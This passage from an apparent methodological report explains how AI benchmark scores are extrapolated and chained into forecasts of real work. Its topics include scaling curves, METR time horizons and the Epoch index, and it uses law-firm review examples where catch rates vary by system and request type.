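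| The codebase or database | The application's results on tasks that use it | Scores for the bare model |
| The instructions to reviewers | The rate of defects that remain after review | The rate of defects in drafts |

When the model changes, its old results can help predict how the new version will perform, which can save a lot of work. Suppose the company has 400 test requests on which the old version succeeded 80% of the time, and can run the new version on only 100 of them. It can use AIPW with the old version as the source model. If the two versions succeed on mostly the same requests, with a correlation of about 0.74, the standard error of the estimated success rate on all 400 falls from about 3.3 percentage points to 2.2. If the new version is very different, the company loses the extra precision but can still rely on the 100 new results.

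Running all 400 requests on both versions would be more informative. If the old version succeeds on 320 and the new one on 328, the gain is two points. Had each version been tested on a separate set of 400 requests, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points. When both versions run the same requests, only the requests on which their results differ contribute to the uncertainty. If the update fixed 20 requests and broke 12, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the gain could still be due to chance.

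The 12 broken requests matter even if the average really improved. Some may be chance failures, and the company can rerun the old version to see how many results change without any update. If most of the 12 involve the same part of the codebase, the company should test that part separately before applying any of A's old results there.

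## From past results to larger models and later periods

The software company can rerun its 400 requests whenever A's developer releases a new version, but it can't test a model that nobody has trained yet. Predicting how well a developer's next and larger model will score, or how good AI will be at programming in two years, requires continuing a trend past its last observation. This is called extrapolation, while prediction within the observed range is called interpolation.

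Developers often extrapolate benchmark scores by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they control it and want to know how a model trained with more of it would score. Outside forecasters usually extrapolate by release date, a proxy for compute, data, methods and everything else that changes over time. Either way, the forecaster has to choose a curve, and often can't tell from the data which one is right.

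### Why the choice of curve matters most outside the data

Researchers have used two curves to describe how a score $R$ improves as a developer spends more compute $C$ on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The log-linear curve adds the same number of points each time compute doubles:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

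The log-sigmoid curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling $A$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The other symbols are constants that the analyst estimates from the data. In this invented example, both curves describe the same benchmark, and the analyst has results only for 1 to 16 units of compute.

| Compute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
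| Log-linear score | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Log-sigmoid score | 26.7 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 64.0 | 71.1 | 75.3 |

Within the observed range, the curves never differ by more than 0.2 points. On a benchmark of 400 items, the standard error of each score would be more than 2 points, so no realistic amount of testing would distinguish the curves. The gap is less than 3 points at 64 units but 18 points at 1,024. This is Goodman's riddle again, except that both hypotheses are believable.

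Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, encountered this problem with real models. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and some coding problems. Both curves, fitted to the scores from the first 200 training steps, matched those scores very well, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. They then continued training to step 350, by which time each run had used nearly twice as much compute.

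The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The mixed run levelled off, and the log-sigmoid curve matched its later scores better on two mathematics benchmarks, a planning benchmark and the overall average. Neither curve, if chosen at step 200, would have been right for both runs. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average were still fairly accurate this far ahead, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

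The curves agree closely in the fitted range because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues prove that both curves approximate the true one, with an error that grows at most with the square of the range's width. A good fit over a narrow range is therefore weak evidence for either curve.

### Predicting larger training runs

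Forecasts by compute work best when the developer keeps everything else the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and measured their accuracy on 12 benchmarks. When the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, they found that a simple formula describes accuracy $Q$ well:

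$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a model's accuracy is 50%, so $-\log Q$ is 0.69. Multiplying compute by 6.7 divides $-\log Q$ by $6.7^{0.2}$, or about 1.46. The result is 0.47, which corresponds to an accuracy of 62%.

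The researchers fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6×10²¹ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible formula that allows the trend to bend once. Each formula did better on six of the 12 benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the simple formula was off by 1.9 points and the flexible one by 5.6. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the errors were 2.6 and 0.4 points, respectively. Neither formula is clearly the right one, but for predictions this far ahead, the choice makes little difference to the average error.

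An older method predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting the next piece of text) from compute, then predicts accuracy from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better, because the errors of the two steps can compound.

From these results, a developer can reasonably forecast the performance of a somewhat larger run with the same recipe. They are much weaker grounds for forecasting a run 1,000 times larger, or a rival's model whose data and training methods are unknown. In the simple formula, accuracy also approaches 100% as compute grows, which can't happen on a benchmark with faulty items. The researchers offer a version with a lower ceiling for such cases.

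### Tasks that small models cannot do yet

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their simple formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. On a hard benchmark, all the runs a team can afford may fall below that threshold. If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the benchmark easier in small steps. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. The hint level $H$ measures how much help the model gets, and $H = 0$ is the original benchmark. Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling that they also estimate, their formula for accuracy is

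$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)}$$

where $C$ is now the logarithm of compute to base 10. Help and compute can substitute for each other in this formula. Suppose $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 6. Showing half the solution then adds 3 to the sum, the same as multiplying compute by about 30. A model trained with 10²⁰ operations that sees half the solution provides information about an unaided model trained with about 3×10²¹.

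The main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the researchers predicted the GSM8K grade-school mathematics score of a model trained with 10²³. The forecast was within three points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

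The ordinary method can fail badly when it has almost no data. Using only the two smallest models in one family, it predicted that the largest would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition. The largest model actually scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by three points.

The comparison somewhat favours hinting, because the researchers left out cases in which every model scored above zero, where an ordinary curve would have had more useful data to fit. On Delphi at long distances, one of the first two kinds of hint gave forecasts that were much too low and the other much too high, so averaging them cancelled much of the error. The errors might not cancel on another benchmark. The third kind needs a suitable stronger model. Its average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies of most models, but 10.2 points with a single copy of each.

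The formula could also be wrong about when models will start to succeed without hints if small models can finish a proof once a hint gives them the opening step, but only much larger models can find that step themselves. The method requires a correct worked solution to every problem, so no one could use it to forecast when models will solve problems that people haven't solved.

### A sigmoid forecast that failed

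In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested longer-range forecasts. They used a 7-billion-parameter model's scores from its first 80,000 training steps to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. One method modeled the scores as a sigmoid function of the logarithm of the number of steps, and another predicted accuracy from the model's loss on general web text.

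Their own method predicted accuracy from a "proxy metric", a measure of how closely the model's word-by-word predictions match a solution written by an expert. A model that can't yet solve a problem may assign fairly high probability to the steps of a good solution, so this measure can improve before accuracy does. The table gives the errors in percentage points for four of the ten benchmarks and the average over all ten.

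| Benchmark | Sigmoid in training steps | Loss | Proxy metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10.5 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 12.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 3.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Average of ten | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, all three methods had an $R^2$ above 0.9 in the fitted range, but the sigmoid's prediction of the final score was off by 10.5 points. On OpenBookQA, the sigmoid's prediction was almost exactly right. The researchers could not have told from a good fit which result to expect.

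The proxy method had an advantage because the researchers chose its metric for how well it extrapolated, not how well it fit. They fitted each of 80 candidates to the first half of the early checkpoints and picked the one that best predicted the second half. All the results come from a single model, so the average error may be quite different for other models.

### One scale for models from different years

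Forecasts by date have an extra difficulty because models improve over time. A test that was hard enough for 2023 models may be too easy for 2026 models, and ceiling effects then hide further progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links old and new benchmarks through the models tested on both. It applies the item response model with each benchmark treated as a single item, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and discrimination for each benchmark.

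Suppose three models are tested on two benchmarks, both with a discrimination of 1. An old model, tested only on the easy benchmark, scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore three units harder. The newest model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. It must be four units more capable than the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

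The researchers applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The method doesn't use release dates, but the capability of the best available models rose fairly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

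Continuing the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this into METR's time horizon, which measures how long the tasks a model can do would take a person. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 such weeks but nearly a year of 40-hour working weeks.

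To see how such a forecast would have done in the past, the researchers fitted a line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The line slightly underestimated progress. Every model that later set a new record was a reasoning model, a type that had only just begun to appear. They chose this date as a hard case for the method.

A small error on the capability scale can mean a large error in time horizon. By their conversion, 0.1 units multiplies the time horizon by about 1.4. When they allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it. Over three years, the difference between 0.55 and 0.689 units a year adds up to 0.42 units, or nearly a fivefold difference in time horizon. The bend is uncertain, though, because their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the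 time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

The published interval for the rate assumes that the trend is a single straight line, so it reflects uncertainty about the slope but not about whether that assumption is correct.

Epoch AI now applies the method to new results in the Epoch Capabilities Index, its index of general capability. The index uses a different zero point and unit, so readers can't check the forecast of 4.4 directly against it. Differences between models are easier to compare. The forecast amounts to a rise between October 2025 and October 2028 of three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which anyone can measure on the current index.

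Another Epoch AI analysis suggests the faster pace may not apply everywhere. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these subjects, so developers can easily use them for reinforcement learning. A fourth metric, WeirdML V2, did not show an acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule one out.

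### METR's time horizon

METR's measure avoids the question of what a unit of capability means by using human working time. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each takes. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

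The model's time horizon $h$ is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and a model with a four-hour horizon may finish four-hour tasks in minutes. It would also be expected to fail about half of them. If $\beta$ is 0.7, the chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks about a quarter as long, or about one hour for this model.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It projected that, if the trend continued, AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's data also showed a possible acceleration in 2024, to a doubling every four months. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,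 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

| Trend continued from one hour in March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 32 hours |
| METR's result for public models | Up to 27 hours |

The faster trend was close to what happened, but the long-run trend was much too slow. With a doubling every seven months, models would have reached a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach it around September 2027. In March 2025, METR had less than two years of data behind the faster trend, so it was reasonable to give both trends some weight.

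The result also allows an early check of the forecast by Ho and colleagues. Their forecast line, which reaches 4.4 in October 2028, passes through about 3.35 in November 2026, which converts to a horizon of 39 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is lower, but the gap is only two or three months of progress at the forecast rate.

A change of tasks complicates all these comparisons. According to a progress report by METR (2026), the tasks behind the original trend mostly took people eight hours or less, so they couldn't have measured a 27-hour horizon with any precision. The November result comes from new, harder tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models, which strongly influence a trend that long.

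The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

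This difference is to be expected. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the time horizons take to double stays the same. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. The doubling time could be wrong if the errors depend on task length. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

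The trend may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The title is stronger than this evidence supports, because a chart can be accurate for benchmark tasks and still predict performance on messier work poorly.

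If the ratio were constant, the benchmark trend would still help forecast real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. But Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated. If so, neither the benchmark's level nor its growth rate applies to real work.

### When the relations between benchmarks change

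Using a forecast of an index to predict how models will do on a particular benchmark requires a second assumption, that the benchmark will remain as closely related to the index as it has been. Ho and colleagues already found exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their general capability, and worse on one that involves images.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* asks whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, one underlying ability produces most of the scores, and they should continue to rise together. If it is contingent, the scores rise together because developers have been working on many skills at once, and the pattern could end when developers change their priorities.

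Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, which may be an example of such a change. Among models from the period in between, April to September 2024, the share was 80%. The 64% comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average, because so few models can't vary in many independent ways.

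The first part of the decline has somewhat better support. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the share had already fallen from 92% to 77% among the models from April to September 2024, with seven models in each period. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of all 19 models with complete results, the share also fell, from 90% to 77%. But in every group large enough to test, the second component was no larger than chance could explain. The evidence suggests that benchmarks became less closely related, but it doesn't establish that a second general ability appeared.

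Pooling all the models almost entirely hides the change. When Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark analysis in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%. The large differences between old and new models keep the pooled share high, just as they inflate correlations between benchmarks.

When the general component's share of variance falls from 92% to 77%, the share outside it rises from 8% to 23%. Even with a perfect forecast of the general component, the typical error in predicting a single benchmark would be about 1.7 times as large as before, so a prediction interval based on the earlier models would be too narrow.

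### What would justify a forecast

The most direct evidence for a forecasting method is its record on forecasts made equally far ahead. In a chronological holdout, the analyst picks a past date, makes a forecast using only the information available then, and compares it with what happened. A method for forecasting two years ahead should be tested on two-year forecasts. BenchPress's test on new releases provides little evidence about its accuracy for models two years away, because many of the new models closely resembled ones already in its table. The backtest by Ho and colleagues covered one year, but their forecast covers three.

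A forecast tested on past results has to use only the information available at the time. Scores published later would change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, and with it the estimated capability of the older models. The choice of benchmarks can also leak later information, because people remember which ones turned out to be useful.

Few independent tests of long-range forecasts are possible. Ten years of data, with the first two years reserved for fitting, allow only four separate two-year tests. An analyst can start a new test every month, but tests that share most of their two years will mostly succeed or fail together. The older tests also come from a time when developers trained models differently, so a good record may reflect conditions that no longer exist. A forecaster with only one relevant test should therefore give a much wider range than a forecaster with ten.

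The forecaster should also report several curves that fit the past about equally well. For time horizons, the doubling time might be shrinking rather than constant. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Four doublings would take 12.4 months, compared with 14.4 at a constant doubling time, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. Ten doublings would take 23 months instead of 36. (This curve must also fail eventually, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 36 months.) The choice between plausible curves matters only if they would lead to different decisions, and in that case the forecast hasn't settled which decision to make.

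Finally, the forecaster should name in advance the events that would break the trend. Reasoning models were one such event, and Ho and colleagues mention two others, a slowdown in the growth of training compute and the automation of AI research. The last may already be under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

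A named event is most useful when people can check for a specific sign that it has happened. For compute, a forecaster could say that the forecast no longer holds if the largest known training run hasn't grown by a stated amount within a year. Without such a commitment, forecasters can easily explain every miss as an exception and leave the method unchanged.

None of these trends measures the share of changes that the software company's engineers undo. A rising index gives the manager some reason to expect the next model to be a better programmer, but the company may then give it harder work, and the share may not fall. The company could record the share each quarter, along with the kind of work and the version of A. After a year it would have four figures, enough to test a one-quarter forecast a few times but not to test a two-year forecast.

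## Why separately supported steps may not support a conclusion

A claim about real work often depends on several projections in a row. The Ontario law firm might reason that its product's model has a high legal-reasoning score, that models with high scores write drafts with few defects, and that lawyers catch most of those defects, so few defective memos will reach clients. The developer could have evidence for the score, an outside researcher could have evidence about the drafts, and the firm could have evidence about its lawyers' reviews. Even if all three are right about what they studied, the conclusion could still be false.

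Reynolds states the general principle as

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are inferences, $C_2 \circ C_1$ is $C_1$ followed by $C_2$, and Warr means there is enough evidence for the intended use. Joining two inferences can be legitimate, but separate evidence for each doesn't show that it is. Sometimes $C_1$ ends at one thing and $C_2$ starts from another. Even when $C_2$ starts where $C_1$ ends, it sometimes works differently depending on where $C_1$ started.

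### Steps that never meet

Reynolds gives an invented example. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the legal texts. Lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for the law itself. Both figures can be correct while a fifth of the memos are defective. This happens if the application misses a controlling case (one a court would have to follow) on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't run their own search. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the review study counted only fabricated citations. Multiplying the 10% of wrong answers by the 1% of fabricated citations that lawyers miss therefore gives an estimate that is far too low, one defective memo in a thousand.

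Writing out the five fields for each study would reveal this gap, because the outcome changes from whether an answer is correct to whether a citation exists. To close the gap, the firm would also have to count missing cases, using a list of controlling authorities that someone prepared without the application.

AI reviewers seem to find omissions hard too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information.

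Similarly, a model that finds an error may fail to fix it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, then revise any solution that a reviewer rejected. The model got 52 right at first. When it reviewed its own work, it rejected 85% of the wrong solutions. If it had corrected all of those and kept its right answers, it would have scored 93. It scored 58, because most of the revisions were still wrong and three spoiled a right answer. A different model, used as the reviewer, rejected only 56% of the wrong solutions, but the final score was 64. The difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance, but the difference between 58 and 93 is far too large for that.

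### Legal research tools

Vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination made a similar mistake, because a trusted database does not guarantee a true answer. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that the vendors had offered no evidence for such claims. It tested three products on 202 preregistered legal questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

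| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so retrieval probably helped. LexisNexis's promise could be true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard too. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of a judge who never existed, it gave a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it presented a rule as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it.

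An AI tool that draws on a trusted database can still give false answers for several reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents but misread them.

Reynolds is not quite right to treat the incomplete answers as a real instance of the missing-case problem. Magesh and colleagues called an answer incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources, which a lawyer can see at once, whereas nothing in the memo shows that a case is missing. They also accepted partly correct answers as correct, so some of the answers they counted as accurate may have omitted something important.

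The questions were deliberately challenging and the products date from spring 2024, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often a firm would see hallucinations today, but they are enough to refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated them.

### Steps that meet but do not carry support across

Suppose researchers avoid all these mismatches. One study compares several systems on the same requests and finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts. Another has lawyers review those drafts and measures how many of the defects they catch. The steps now match, because both studies use the same systems, requests and definition of a defect.

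Let $B$ be a system's benchmark result, $D$ whether its draft is defective, and $Z$ whether the final memo is defective. For a system and a request drawn at random from the target population,

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B)$$

For each possible state of the draft, the formula multiplies the chance of that state by the chance that it leads to a defective memo, and then adds the results. The first study estimates $P(D \mid B)$. The review study estimates $P(Z \mid D)$, which is an average over all the systems, but the formula requires $P(Z \mid D, B)$, the chance for systems with a particular benchmark result. The average can safely take its place if

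$$P(Z \mid D, B) = P(Z \mid D)$$

This condition is called conditional independence. It means that once someone knows whether a draft is defective, the benchmark result doesn't help them predict whether the memo will be defective. Without this condition, the forecast could be right only if the errors happened to cancel.

Suppose the review study contains equal numbers of drafts from strong and weak systems, and review never adds a defect.

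| | Strong systems | Weak systems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Defects that review catches | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Defects predicted to remain | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Defects that do remain | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, so the pooled catch rate is 90%. Applying that rate to each group gives a forecast of one remaining defect for the strong systems and four for the weak ones. The strong systems actually leave five and the weak ones none. The mistake is easy to miss because the forecast total is correct, but the forecast wrongly ranks the weak systems as having more remaining defects than the strong ones.

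Reynolds suggests that this could happen if the strong systems' defects are often missing cases, which reviewers overlook, while the weak systems' defects are invented citations, which reviewers catch. Recording the two types of defect separately would then correct the forecast. If reviewers catch every invented citation and no missing case, regardless of which system wrote the draft, the condition holds for each type and the formula gives the correct answers of five and zero.

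Reynolds concedes that whether the steps count as connected therefore depends on how precisely the studies describe a defect. If the descriptions are precise enough, anyone can find the mismatch by comparing the two records. Otherwise, someone has to know enough about legal drafting to suspect it.

The condition fails when language models check each other's work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge solutions without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

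On one set of fairly easy problems, the gap between two models shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 after GPT-4o removed the solutions it judged to be wrong. Over whole datasets, such checking usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong model. These percentages won't apply to a law firm, because the models are old and the checkers weren't people. But a prediction based on the average share of errors caught would have been too optimistic about the best models.

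### When reviewers respond to the score

A catch rate can also vary because reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer whose chance of finding a defect within $V$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, say five minutes. A reviewer who weighs this time against the cost of a missed defect will check until the share of drafts that go out with a defect falls to a certain level, which is about 0.85% in Lijo's example. If 40% of drafts are defective, reaching that level takes about 19 minutes per draft and catches 98% of the defects. If only 10% are defective, it takes about 12 minutes and catches 92%. Better drafts save the reviewer time, but the final memos are no better. Every defect is equally easy to find, yet the catch rate still depends on which system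 wrote the draft.

That reviewer knows the drafting system's true error rate. In an experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs that each contained nine figures, and told it that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

People may respond in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Knowing that their product came top of a leaderboard may therefore lead the firm's lawyers to catch a smaller share of its errors.

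Uncertainty also accumulates across steps. If seven steps each rest on an interval with a 95% chance of containing the truth, and their errors are independent, the chance that all seven intervals contain it is about 70%. The errors may not be independent, because studies often use the same items, the same graders or related models. For example, a grader who overlooks missing cases will make both the drafts and the review look better than they are.

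### The law firm's results by request type

The results in Reynolds's study of the Ontario firm are constructed, but the study shows what measuring these steps involves. It uses the design described earlier, with a limit of 3% on defects after review. Before the product drafts anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite. If they judged the memos only against the search results, they would not notice a case that the search had missed. Scorers then grade each memo before and after review. The share of defects removed, shown in the table, assumes that review adds no new defects.

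| Request type and search | Defective drafts (of 200) | Defective final memos | Defects removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 | 1 | 97% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | 96% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 | 18 | 65% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | 61% | Defeated |

Under ordinary search, 19% of drafts for one request type have defects, compared with 26% for the other. Lawyers then remove nearly all the defects from the first type but only about two-thirds from the second, so the final memos differ far more, with defects in 0.5% and 9%. A firm that tested only the drafts would have missed this larger difference.

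An average catch rate would also have misled the firm. Across both types under ordinary search, review removes 71 of 90 defects, or 79%. Applied to the termination-clause drafts, this rate predicts defects in 4% of final memos. That is above the firm's limit, but the constructed rate is well below it. For reasonable notice, the average predicts 5.5%, but the constructed rate is 9%. The type of request matters here as the type of system did in the earlier example.

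### A local test can replace the benchmark

The firm's study measures the memos directly, so the firm no longer needs the developer's benchmark to predict them. The study does not confirm that the benchmark predicts legal work. Reynolds calls this relation replacement, as opposed to composition, in which one study's conclusion is a premise for the next. In a third relation, convergence, several studies separately support the same claim.

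A conclusion rests on replacement rather than composition if it would be just as well supported without the earlier study. This is true of the conclusion about the termination-clause memos. The distinction matters because the vendor might cite the firm's success as proof that its benchmark score carries over to practice, but results from a single product can't show that.

The firm could still use the benchmark to decide which products to try, but that is another projection. In the example with strong and weak systems, a firm that shortlisted only the strong ones would have excluded the systems whose final memos had no defects, although its lawyers would have had only one-eighth as many corrections to make.

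### What an average discards

A later step may need information that an earlier report has averaged away. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 items, then adds irrelevant text to each item and tests it again. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the model's score on item $i$. If half the items go up by 0.20 and half go down by 0.20, the mean change is zero:

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(50 \times 0.20 - 50 \times 0.20\right) = 0$$

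The developer can truthfully report that irrelevant text made no difference on average. But if a firm's requests resemble the items that got worse, the firm will see a drop of 0.20. Averaging the size of each change and ignoring its direction,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|$$

gives 0.20 here, so reporting this figure alongside the mean would show that the changes had cancelled out.

Neither figure shows failures that stay the same. Reynolds describes a third set of results, in which ten items carry a serious expected loss both with and without the added text. No score changes, so both measures are zero, just as they would be for a model with no serious failures. A firm that wants to know how often its memos will be defective needs to measure the failures as well as the changes.

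In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this kind of cancellation in real models. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question. Eight models each answered every question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it.

Even if the added text had no effect, a model's success rate on a question would vary between two sets of 20 answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated this variation by comparing random samples of the answers given without the added text, and subtracted it from the results. The table gives some of the corrected results in percentage points.

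| Model and benchmark | Change in mean accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA Diamond | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Grok's average hardly changed, although its success rate fell by about 21 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Across all 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in mean accuracy was under 0.7 points in either direction, while the median change per question was about 4 points. Reynolds cites 6.8 points for the same experiment, but that figure appears to include the noise.

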